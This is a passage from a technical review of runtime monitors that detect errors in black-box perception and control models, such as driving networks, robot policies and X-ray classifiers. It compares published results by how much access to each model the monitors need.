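The overlap rule flagged a street scene in which a detector had drawn boxes for three trucks where there was only one. The flicker rule can detect errors only after a delay. A car detected in frames 1 and 2 but not in frame 3 may have left the picture. The monitor can identify the gap as an error only when the car reappears in frame 4, by which time the system has already acted on frame 3.

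Assertions about unlikely scenes sometimes raise false alarms, for instance when cars really are parked so closely that their boxes overlap. They also miss consistent errors. If a detector never detects a pedestrian, there is no box to flicker or overlap with another. And assertions cover only the kinds of failure that engineers anticipated when they wrote the rules.

The paper also uses assertions to improve a model. In one experiment, the researchers retrained a detector on 750 frames that had triggered the flicker rule and 250 random ones. A buyer of a closed model can't retrain it, but could send flagged frames to the supplier as evidence of a fault.

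### Asking again with a changed input

A monitor can also query the model twice and compare the answers. Repeating the same input is useful with language models whose output is partly random. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, the monitor can instead change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answer. Software testers call such a prediction a metamorphic relation.

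Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, apply this to networks that steer a vehicle by following a lane. Their monitor, MarMot, makes one of five changes to each camera image. It can darken the image, change its contrast, add noise, blur it slightly or mirror it. The first four should leave the steering angle almost the same, and mirroring should reverse it. The alarm score is the difference between the expected and actual answers:

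$$u = \left|\,\text{expected answer} - \text{actual answer}\,\right|$$

If the network steers 10 degrees to the right for an image, it should steer 10 degrees to the left for the mirrored image. If it steers only 3 degrees to the left, *u* is 7. MarMot combines the scores of the last ten images, giving the most weight to the latest. It raises an alarm if the total is more than 10 percent above the highest value in a set of normal recordings.

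The researchers drove a small four-wheeled robot around two indoor tracks marked with coloured tape. Some recordings had artificial fog, noise or other filters on the camera images, and some had physical disturbances such as an obstacle or a covered line. In others, the images were normal but the steering network was faulty, for instance because 20 percent of its training labels were random. The table shows the share of recordings with an alarm on the first and second tracks. It compares mirroring, MarMot's best test overall, with SelfOracle's best autoencoder, which uses only the input.

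| Recordings | Mirror test | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot left the track** | | |
| Filtered images | 35%, 65% | 17%, 27% |
| Altered surroundings | 44%, 56% | 18%, 11% |
| Faulty network | 100%, 100% | 12%, 9% |
| **Robot stayed on the track** | | |
| Normal conditions | 0%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| Filtered images | 50%, 8% | 8%, 6% |
| Altered surroundings | 22%, 44% | 16%, 20% |
| Faulty network | 53%, 23% | 1%, 16% |

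The mirror test's clearest advantage over an input monitor is with faulty networks, because the fault doesn't show in the images. But the test also raised many alarms when the robot stayed on the track. Some of these may be useful, since an operator would probably want to know about a badly trained network before it caused an accident. A higher threshold would have separated the faulty networks that drove the robot off the track from those that didn't, but finding it requires recordings of failures. The results for altered surroundings are less certain, because they come from only nine recordings of each kind per track.

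The comparison came out differently in a driving simulator. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder detected all the cases in which bad weather made the car leave the road, while the mirror test detected 54 percent. For faulty networks, changing the contrast worked best, detecting 88 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent for the autoencoder and 43 percent for the mirror test. The best test for one vehicle may therefore not be the best for another.

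MarMot needs no training data, logits or confidence scores, but the model's supplier must permit at least one extra query per image. Four of the five tests ran on the robot's own computer within the tenth of a second between images. The designer must also choose image changes that the model should be able to handle. For example, mirroring would not be a fair test of overtaking, because cars usually overtake on only one side.

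This method can also miss consistent errors. A network that steers straight ahead whatever the camera shows will pass all five of MarMot's tests, because its output for every altered image exactly matches what the tests require.

### Learning from simulated failures

A simulation gives the designer the true state of the scene, which real operation doesn't. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, by Torfah and Seshia (2022), uses simulations to build a monitor that predicts when the system is about to leave safe conditions.

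To learn the monitor, they use counterexample-guided refinement, which works as a loop:

1. Run the complete system under various simulated conditions and record which runs are safe.
2. Fit a monitor to the observations from those runs.
3. Search for a run on which the monitor's prediction is wrong.
4. Add this counterexample to the data and fit the monitor again.

Suppose the first monitor learns that light rain is safe, and the search then finds that the car leaves its lane in light rain when the sun is low. The next version must account for both the rain and the height of the sun. Conformance testing, which compares the monitor's predictions with the system's behavior, shows whether another round is necessary.

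Vardal and colleagues also learned a monitor from a model's answers, but they fixed the levels of haze and blur in advance. A search for counterexamples can instead concentrate on conditions where the current monitor is wrong. Torfah and Seshia evaluated their framework on an autonomous driving case study. The simulator limits what any such monitor can learn. If the simulated road never reflects the sun, the search will not find failures caused by reflections.

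### What another sensor adds

A system can sometimes measure the consequences of an error directly. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) consider a company that builds a vehicle with components from other suppliers and often has no access to the training data or internals of the networks it uses. They argue that the company should focus on accidents rather than on every wrong answer. If a car's detector mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, the car may still keep a safe distance.

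One of their examples is an aircraft that taxis along a runway while a network estimates its distance from the centreline from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line. If $d_t$ is the actual distance at time *t*, according to GPS, the safety metric is

$$y_t = |d_t| - 5$$

A value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor takes the recent values of this metric, the network's recent outputs and the operating conditions, such as the angle of the sun, and predicts a range of values for the metric over the next few moments. It raises an alarm if the upper end of that range is zero or more. For example, an aircraft that is 3.5 metres from the line has a metric of −1.5. If the middle forecast is −0.6 but the upper end is 0.3, the monitor raises an alarm.

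Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models on the aircraft and on a lane-keeping car, both in simulation. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for forecasting, predicted imminent violations most accurately and was fast enough for practical use.

GPS helps here because its errors are largely independent of the camera network's. The network might report a steady distance of 0.2 metres while the aircraft drifts from 1 metre to 3. Nothing in those outputs looks suspicious, and a high confidence score would make them more convincing, but the GPS readings would show the drift.

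A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. In a street scene from *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, a camera-based detector missed a car, while a lidar-based model found the car but made a nearby truck too large. A check for agreement flags the scene, but a system that always used the lidar model's output would get the truck wrong. For the check to catch errors, the two sensors also have to fail under different conditions. A second camera would help little in thick fog, because both cameras would miss the car.

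## How well do monitors work with full access, and what is lost without the internals?

Dario and colleagues had full access to the runway network because they trained it themselves. They built one monitor from its specification, one from its training images and one from its logits. Their results give a baseline for judging what a buyer loses without a model's internals.

### Three monitors on one network

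Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by the shares of all images on which it catches an error (safety gain), misses one (residual hazard) or rejects a correct output (availability cost). They simplify measures that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, by counting every error equally and treating every rejection as safe. In the original version, errors can differ in importance, so overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement can count for less than overlooking one on the road. A false alarm can also reduce safety. For example, a monitor might catch 10 errors in 100 images, each worth one unit of safety, and raise 30 false alarms. If each false alarm leads to a slightly risky manoeuvre that reduces safety by 0.1 units, the safety gain falls from 0.10 to 0.07. If the reduction is 0.4 units, the safety gain is −0.02, and the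 system would be safer without the monitor.

The table gives their results per 100 ordinary test images. The last column shows how many errors one would expect to catch by rejecting the same number of images at random, and is not from their paper.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
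| Approach-cone rules | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Logits | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Rules and image properties | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| Rules and logits | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 5.6 |
| Image properties and logits | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 5.5 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the three monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they also reject 31.1 correct outputs per 100 images. The network is wrong on 17.7 percent of the images that all three accept, compared with 20.2 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

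Only the logit monitor does much better than chance, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would. The image-property monitor beats chance by about five images out of 2,212. This comparison is less fair to the approach-cone rules, which are meant to enforce the specification rather than predict errors.

If a supplier withheld the logits, the buyer could use only the rules and the image properties to monitor the model. The share of errors caught would fall from 48 to 37 percent, and the remaining monitors would be hardly better at finding errors than random rejection. These figures come from three simple monitors, none of which uses gradients, earlier layers or examples of failures, so the experiment provides a baseline for full access but not an upper limit.

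### Ordinary and corrupted images

On Dario and colleagues' corrupted images, the averages over all 15 combinations of corruption and severity are very different from the results on ordinary images:

| Images | Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Ordinary | Logits | 20% | 8% |
| Corrupted | Image properties | 82% | 71% |
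| Corrupted | Logits | 19% | 17% |

The logit monitor does better on ordinary images, but on corrupted ones it loses that advantage and does no better than chance. The input monitor catches most of the errors on corrupted images, but largely because it rejects most of the images. In five of the 15 combinations it rejected every image, which has the same effect as switching the network off. That may be the right response to very noisy images, but a monitor can do it without being able to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

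The two monitors also have very different false-alarm rates, so the table doesn't show which would catch more errors at the same rate. To find out, the designers would have to narrow the accepted ranges of the logits until both monitors rejected the same number of correct outputs.

### Uncertainty in simulated driving

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared monitors that need different kinds of access to a steering network. The two new ones measure how much the network's answer varies:

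- A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start training from different random weights. The alarm score is the variance of their steering angles. If five networks answer 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they answer −8, 3, 10, 0 and 5 degrees, the average is still 2, but the variance is 35.6.
- Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and switches off a random selection of its neurons each time it runs. The monitor runs the same image many times and computes the variance of the answers.

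They compared these with SelfOracle, the autoencoder that uses only camera images, and ThirdEye, a 2022 monitor that uses the network's internals. ThirdEye computes a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the steering angle and derives its alarm score from changes in the heatmap.

The test used more than 70 existing simulations with 265 failures. Some simulations had extreme weather or darkness, and some had milder rain, fog or snow. The rest had clear weather but a faulty steering network, for instance one that was poorly trained. The table shows averages over all three groups and over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

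| Monitor | What the designer needs | Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Alarms that were genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | Training data and a design for the network, to train 50 copies | 0.1% | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 | The same, for 5 copies | 0.1% | 94% | 78% |
| Dropout, 32 runs per image | The right to alter and retrain the network | 1% | 92% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | Training images | 1% | 79% | 60% |
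| ThirdEye | The network's internals for every image, and normal recordings | 5% | 88% | 24% |

The paper reports a 6 to 15 percent increase in failures detected. These appear to be percentage points, since the ensembles detected 94 percent of failures, ThirdEye 88 percent, and SelfOracle 79 percent.

Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds for each monitor and reported the one with the best F₃ score, rather than comparing the monitors at one false-alarm rate. The F₃ score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, but gives much more weight to catching failures. For example, a monitor that catches every failure but raises four false alarms for each genuine one scores 0.71, slightly more than a monitor that achieves 70 percent on both measures.

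The ensembles caught more failures despite having the strictest threshold, so the unequal thresholds don't explain their lead. Dropout and SelfOracle both had a nominal rate of 1 percent. Dropout caught more failures but raised many more false alarms, and the difference between their F₃ scores was not statistically significant. ThirdEye had the loosest threshold, so its nine-point advantage over SelfOracle is weak evidence about the value of internals.

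The search for good settings also favoured the new methods. Grewal and colleagues tested 30 ensembles and 63 combinations of dropout settings, then reported the best results from those same simulations. SelfOracle and ThirdEye each had one configuration, taken from the earlier papers. Grewal and colleagues are also inconsistent about where they counted false alarms. They specify normal drives in one place, but elsewhere they attribute the low share of genuine alarms to measuring false alarms in anomalous conditions.

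The results for each group of simulations are more informative than the averages. Each cell shows the share of failures caught, then the share of alarms that were correct.

| Simulations | Ensemble of 50 | SelfOracle | ThirdEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 100%, 100% | 95%, 72% | 94%, 19% |
| Milder rain, fog or snow | 90%, 91% | 84%, 44% | 75%, 12% |
| Faulty network, clear weather | 93%, 98% | 57%, 65% | 95%, 43% |

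As in the runway experiment, the input monitor works well when the images are unusual and poorly when the fault is in the network. ThirdEye's looser threshold probably accounts for some of the 38-point difference on faulty networks, but the table doesn't show how much.

The ensembles' success on faulty networks is harder to interpret. The simulations were recordings from earlier work, but Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for their ensembles. The ensembles therefore seem to have scored images from drives that other networks controlled. If so, they didn't measure the faulty network's uncertainty, and may instead have reacted to the unusual views a camera records as a car drifts out of its lane. In that case, a buyer with suitable driving data could build a similar monitor without the supplier's weights, even though the paper describes the method as white-box.

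The ensemble's lead in failures caught also shrinks when warnings come earlier. Three seconds before a failure, the ensemble of 50 caught 84 percent of failures and ThirdEye caught 82 percent. However, 89 percent of the ensemble's alarms were genuine, compared with only 24 percent of ThirdEye's.

### Benchmarks sorted by access

Many studies compare more monitors than this on the same networks, and one can regroup their results by what information each monitor uses. Guérin and colleagues tested two monitors that use activations (the Mahalanobis distance and boxes) and four that they describe as logit-based: the highest probability and the energy score, each with and without ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before the network computes its logits. A buyer who receives only logits could use only the two monitors without ReAct.

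They compared every pair of monitors over 54 scenarios with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method consistently beats another and gives more weight to larger differences. The boxes caught the largest share of the network's errors but showed no such advantage in detecting unfamiliar images. ReAct's benefits were also clearest in detecting errors.

The tests don't settle whether activations are more useful than logits, because the monitors had different false-alarm rates. The box monitor has no adjustable threshold, and the experimenters set the other monitors' thresholds to get the best F1 score, which balances errors caught against false alarms. Finding those thresholds also required labelled errors, which a designer may not have.

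Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) present a tool for building and comparing monitors in *Monitizer*. They applied 19 monitors to a small network trained on handwritten digits. The table shows AUROCs for four of them, from the least access to the most:

| Monitor | Reads | Noise | Higher contrast | Inverted colours | Rotation | Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Probabilities | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
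| Energy | Logits | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis | Activations | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| GradNorm | Gradients | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

GradNorm, which needs the most access, was the best of the 19 monitors on noise. On inverted colours it had an AUROC of 0, meaning it ranked every inverted digit as more familiar than every ordinary one. The energy score did worse than the highest probability on three of the five tests, although it uses more information. Azeem and colleagues conclude that users must choose a monitor for the kind of input they want to detect.

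Either the energy score or the largest-logit score in this comparison probably has the wrong sign. The energy is close to the negative of the largest logit, so monitors based on the two should give similar results. Instead, their AUROCs add up to exactly 1 in all five tests, for instance 0.82 and 0.18 on Japanese characters. A sign error would not explain GradNorm's result, since its AUROC is well above 0.5 on three tests.

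How the supplier trained the network can also change the ranking. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on the same ImageNet images but by different methods. Detection of unfamiliar images improved as accuracy on ordinary images rose to 76 percent, the level of the standard version, and declined slightly beyond that. Some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of training images, narrow the distribution of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

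Detectors that rely on outputs or on particular activation patterns declined most, while those based on distances or statistics of the activations were more stable. The exceptions were two output-only methods, which declined little or not at all, and ReAct, which declined sharply. The loss from missing activations may therefore depend on how the model was trained, which a buyer of a closed model often doesn't know.

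These benchmarks measure how well monitors detect unfamiliar images. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors could detect a robot's failures, and grouped the monitors by the information they use. The robot's model, π₀.₅, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper's own monitor, the progress probe, applies a linear formula to the model's activations to estimate what share of the task remains. Suppose a successful run takes 100 steps on average, so 40 percent of the task should remain after 60 steps. If the probe estimates that 75 percent remains, the robot is well behind schedule, and the alarm score is 0.35.

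The table shows AUROCs for telling the moments after a failure from normal ones. For "new" tasks, the researchers built the monitors on three tasks and tested them on three others.

| Monitor | Reads | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, image version | Images | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| FIPER, image part | Images | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
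| FIPER, action part | Planned movements | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| STAC | Planned movements | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| FAIL-Detect, activation version | Activations | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Progress probe | Activations | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| SAFE-MLP | Activations, with labelled failures for training | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

On known tasks in simulation, the image monitors came close to the best activation monitors and beat the progress probe. On new tasks in simulation, an output monitor did as well as the probe. The probe had a large lead only on the real robot, where SAFE-MLP, which reads the same activations, did no better than the image monitors. The real-robot results are less certain because they come from only 20 runs per task. The differences among monitors with the same access are often larger than the differences between levels of access.

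In a second robot study, *ReAP* (2026), the robot's model took 67 milliseconds per decision by itself and 224 with STAC, which does not use the internals. SAFE-MLP added no measurable time because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. It was also more accurate than STAC on all three real-robot tasks. For stacking plates, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures and the share of successes identified correctly) was 0.89, compared with 0.72 for STAC.

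### Comparisons that change less at once

Most of these experiments vary both the monitor's method and its access to the model. When a Mahalanobis monitor beats an energy monitor, it could be because activations contain more information, because distances are a better way to use that information, or because one method happens to suit the test images. A few comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of a single kind of information.

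The highest probability and the energy score use almost the same information, but only the energy score keeps the overall level of the logits. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tests both on networks trained on eight specialised image collections, such as food, rocks and satellite photographs. The average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from other domains was 0.80 for the highest probability and 0.84 for the energy score. Monitors that read activations did better, at 0.88 for nearest neighbours and 0.92 for the Mahalanobis distance.

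The loss varied greatly between collections. Moving from the Mahalanobis distance to the energy score lowered the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.78 on tissue images and from 0.78 to 0.56 on rocks. On food photographs, the energy score was slightly better. These averages are for images very different from the training data, so the loss could be larger or smaller for errors on ordinary images.

Guérin and colleagues separately tested the value of knowing which training images the network gets wrong. Their ResNet misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR10's training set. Leaving these images out stops a few outliers from stretching the monitor's boxes. Over the 54 scenarios, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent. The share of rejections that were justified stayed at 68 percent after rounding, though the statistical test detected a slight decline. A buyer who has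 the training images but not their correct labels would not get this small improvement.

Bhardwaj and colleagues come closest to measuring how much a monitor gains from the model's own activations. They built the same linear probe from the same successful runs, using activations from different models. The AUROC was 0.93 with π₀.₅'s own activations and 0.88 with those of PaliGemma, the public model on which π₀.₅ is built. A buyer without access to the robot model's internals could therefore run PaliGemma on the same camera images and instructions, and would lose 0.05 in AUROC. Robometer, a model trained to judge robots' progress, was a poorer substitute. The probe reached only 0.61 with its activations, or 0.81 after further training on the robot's tasks.

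The two versions of FAIL-Detect in the robot table also use related methods on different inputs. Replacing activations with general-purpose image features lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.86 on known tasks and from 0.69 to 0.56 on the real robot, but raised it from 0.57 to 0.66 on new tasks in simulation. The two versions compute their scores slightly differently, so this comparison isolates the effect of the inputs less well than the one with PaliGemma.

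### Thresholds without examples of the threat

Even a fair ranking of monitors can mislead if the thresholds depend on examples of the very threat that the monitor is supposed to catch. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* They used four monitors, three image datasets and two network architectures, and tested each combination against nine threats, including new classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks. For each of the 216 cases, they set the threshold with four different collections of labelled images:

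- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test;
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats;
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

A designer also needs a rule for choosing the best threshold. F1 is a common choice, but it can favour a monitor that rejects everything. If 90 percent of the examples are errors, such a monitor has an F1 score of 0.95. In 116 of 864 early trials, the chosen threshold rejected every test image. The geometric mean avoids this:

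$$g=\sqrt{\text{share of errors caught}\times\text{share of correct outputs accepted}}$$

A monitor that rejects everything has a *g* of 0. One that catches 60 percent of errors and accepts 95 percent of correct outputs has a *g* of 0.75, and one that catches 80 percent and accepts 85 percent has a *g* of 0.82.

Examples of the actual threat gave the best thresholds. Without them, using only ordinary images and the geometric mean worked better than adding examples of other threats. The other threats were too varied. The network classified some very unusual images correctly but misclassified some that looked almost normal, so the alarm scores of correct and wrong answers spread out and overlapped.

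Dang and colleagues also tested the common rule of setting the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 percent of correct outputs. This rule raised fewer false alarms than using the geometric mean but caught fewer errors, and it scored worse on both measures that balance false alarms against missed errors. It can still suit a system that tolerates only 5 percent false alarms.

Many experimenters choose thresholds or other settings using examples of the same threats that appear in the test, so published results may be too optimistic for unforeseen threats. A buyer may sometimes be better placed than the supplier to choose these settings, because the people who operate a camera know whether to expect fog, dust or glare and can collect labelled examples of it.

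### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would measure the value of each kind of information separately. Let *A* be everything a designer could have, and *I* the information that the supplier withholds. The loss is the difference between the best monitor with *I* and the best monitor without it:

$$\text{loss}(I)=\max_{m\,\in\,M(A)} R_{5\%}(m)\;-\;\max_{m\,\in\,M(A\setminus I)} R_{5\%}(m)$$

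Here *M*(*A*) is the set of monitors that a designer can build with information *A*, and $R_{5\%}(m)$ is the share of errors that monitor *m* catches when it rejects 5 percent of correct outputs. A designer can ignore some of the information, so *M*(*A*) includes every monitor that needs only part of *A*. A designer with access to gradients could still choose the Mahalanobis distance, so the Monitizer results do not mean that this access makes monitoring worse.

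In practice, the experimenter would:

1. fix the model, the definition of an error and the test images, including ordinary images, corrupted ones and new classes;
2. choose the information to withhold, and give the designers on both sides the same candidate methods, apart from those that need it, and the same time to tune them;
3. choose the best monitor and its threshold on separate data, without examples of the threats in the test;
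4. report the errors caught and the actual false-alarm rate for each kind of test image;
5. repeat the test with several models that differ in how their developers trained them.

Monitors need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate because those with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of failures. In the robot simulation, SAFE-MLP and the progress probe had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.91 for identifying failed runs. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, SAFE-MLP caught 77 percent of failures by the end of the run and the probe caught 64 percent. Halfway through the run, the probe had caught 19 percent and SAFE-MLP 8 percent. If a system must act early, the test should also set a deadline for the warning.

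A threshold set on ordinary images may cause far more false alarms in fog, so the experimenter should also compare the monitors with the threshold reset to give a 5 percent false-alarm rate within each group of images. Comparing them at the original threshold predicts how they would behave in use, while comparing them at the reset thresholds shows whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones in fog or only recognise the fog.

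Both monitors should be tested on the same errors, because the overlap between the errors they catch affects whether a difference in their totals could be chance. Suppose a test contains 200 errors, and the monitor with access to activations catches 130 while the one without catches 116. If the first monitor catches those same 116 and 14 more, its advantage is almost certainly real. But the difference could easily be chance if the first catches 54 errors that the second misses and the second catches 40 that the first misses.

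The effect of withholding information also depends on what the designer still has. A monitor loses nothing without the logits if it receives the activations that feed the final layer and the designer has that layer's weights, because it can then compute the logits itself. Withholding both the logits and those activations could make the monitor much worse. The most useful tests would therefore remove information in the combinations that suppliers withhold, such as all internal values, or the training data but not the weights.

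## What happens when the training data are unknown?

Most monitors compare a model's inputs or activations with those of its training examples, but even users of an open-weight model may not have those examples.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of knowledge about training data. The data are fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. Splitting the middle level in two helps a buyer, because summary statistics and a similar public dataset support different monitors.

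| What the operator has | Monitors that still work | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | All, given the necessary access to the model | Nothing |
| A description or statistics | Rules and limits on image properties; boxes and Mahalanobis distances, if the supplier provides statistics of the activations | Nearest neighbours, and autoencoders that the operator would have to train |
| A similar public dataset | All, fitted to the substitute | Any assurance that "familiar" means familiar to the model |
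| Nothing | Rules from the specification, tests with altered inputs, other sensors, and scores computed from logits, probabilities or the final layer's weights | Any direct comparison with the training data |

The supplier might have a legal duty to publish the description. Most of these monitors also need ordinary inputs to set a threshold. An operator who gets nothing from the supplier can record these inputs on site, and they can also serve as the calibration set for conformal p-values.

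### How much of the training data is enough?

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a monitor that needs very little training data. Its score is the amount by which a new image would increase the variety of the training images in a class. The designer scales the activation vectors of the class's *N* images to length 1 and finds the main direction *u* in which they point. The number λ is the share of their total squared length that lies along *u*. For a new image with scaled activations *h*, the score is

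$$\Delta(x) = \ln \lambda^2 - \ln\frac{N^2\lambda^2 + 2N\lambda\alpha + 1}{(N+1)^2}, \qquad \alpha = (u \cdot h)^2$$

Suppose a class has 99 images and λ is 0.9. An image that points in the main direction has an α of 1, and one at right angles to it has an α of 0. Multiplying by *N*, which corrects for the size of the class, gives them scores of −0.22 and 1.98. The monitor adds up the scores for the most likely classes, weighted by the network's confidence in each.

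The method needs training data, but 1 percent of the data is enough. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.890 with 1 percent and 0.886 with all of it. For CIFAR10, 1 percent is 500 images. The sample must be representative, so 500 images that the supplier chose for marketing would not be suitable.

With ten classes and 512 activations, the finished monitor stores about 5,000 numbers, compared with 25.6 million for nearest neighbours. A supplier could release those 5,000 numbers instead of its images.

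### When the reference sample doesn't match

Suppose a supplier trained a model on images with an average brightness between 60 and 180, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The operator doesn't know this range, so it builds a monitor that accepts the range in its own sample, 100 to 200.

| Brightness | In the training data? | In the operator's sample? | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
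| Below 60 | No | No | Reject |
| 60 to 100 | Yes | No | Reject |
| 100 to 180 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| 180 to 200 | No | Yes | Accept |
| Above 200 | No | No | Reject |

The monitor rejects an image with a brightness of 70, which is within the model's training distribution, and accepts one with a brightness of 190, which is outside it. Both decisions are wrong for an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor. Two numbers from the supplier would be enough to correct the monitor.

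The operator may not want to change its monitor's brightness limits to match the supplier's. Suppose it labels 1,000 of its images, 200 of them brighter than 180, and finds that the model is wrong on 8 of the 200 bright images (4 percent) and 24 of the other 800 (3 percent). A monitor with the supplier's limits would reject all 200 bright images, discarding 192 correct answers to catch 8 errors. If the model had been wrong on 60 of the bright images, the operator would have good reason to lower its upper limit to 180, and it would have learned this without the supplier's help. The model may work well on an image with a brightness of 70, but the operator has never measured its accuracy there, so rejecting the image is a reasonable precaution.

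### Local data with measured accuracy

The argument for using validated local data as the reference, even when the training data are available, is that the monitor then detects departures from the conditions in which someone has measured the model's performance. An unlabeled sample doesn't give this benefit, because it shows only which inputs are common at the site.

*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) describes MMC+, a monitor that needs neither the training data nor the activations of the network it watches. That network checks chest X-rays for nine findings. MMC+ compares the last 30 days of X-rays with a reference period in which the network's accuracy is known. It combines differences in the data recorded with each image, the image's appearance as encoded by a general-purpose medical model, and the network's predictions.

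They tested it on 90,581 X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, with October to December 2019 as the reference period. The score rose steeply in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and stayed high. The table shows how often the network's AUROC for a finding remained within three standard deviations of its average in the reference period. They derived the alarm threshold, a score of 10, without using the pandemic data.

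| Finding | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 100% | 100% |

An alarm did not always mean that the network had become worse, since it became better at detecting lung opacity but worse at detecting enlarged hearts. One likely reason for the decline is that the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20 percent to over 40 percent, and the heart looks larger in those images. A low score did not guarantee stable accuracy either. The AUROC for enlarged hearts was outside its normal range in 29 percent of the periods without an alarm.

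Once conditions settle, the operator can choose a new reference period. When Merkow and colleagues recalibrated MMC+ with data from late 2020, the score returned to its normal range. Recalibration would have had this effect whether or not the network was accurate, and the network was still poor at detecting enlarged hearts at that time. The operator therefore has to check the network's accuracy, and fix any problem, before accepting the new period as normal.

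The evidence comes from one hospital and one very large change. Successive 30-day periods overlap by 29 days, so the hundreds of periods in the test provide far fewer independent observations. The experiment also doesn't show that local data make a better reference than training data. The network was trained on X-rays taken at the same hospital in the three months before the reference period, so the two references would probably have given similar results.

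### What local data can't show

An operator who relies on local data does not learn about gaps in the training data. For example, a local sample may not reveal a problem with the rare traffic signs that Hodge and colleagues describe. If a sign appears in one image in 1,000, a labelled sample of 2,000 images will contain about two examples. A network that misreads half of these signs has a 25 percent chance of reading both correctly. Someone with the training data could count how often the sign appears there and test the network on that sign specifically.

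The operator also doesn't know which training examples the model got wrong. In the box-monitor test by Guérin and colleagues, using this information raised the share of errors caught only from 75 to 77 percent. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹), but it is small compared with the variation between scenarios (a standard deviation of almost 20 percentage points).

An operator with labelled local images can leave out the misclassified ones, as the method in *Outside the Box* already does. Losing the list of training errors therefore matters little for this type of monitor, though it might matter more for a network that makes many mistakes on its own training set.

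### Scores that need no training data

Energy and confidence scores don't use training data, but they discard most of the information in the activations. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents ClaFR, a method that uses the activations without a reference set. ClaFR defines "normal" by the weights of the network's final layer, which training has adapted to the known classes.

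The designer arranges these weights in a matrix *W*, with a row for each activation and a column for each class, and applies a singular value decomposition:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of *U* are directions in the space of activations, and the singular values in Σ show how strongly the final layer responds to each direction. The designer keeps the strongest directions, enough to account for about 90 percent of the sum of the singular values, and calls them $U_M$. The score for an image with activations *z* is the length of the part of *z* that lies along these directions, after scaling *z* to length 1:

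$$S(x) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}\,U_M \right\rVert$$

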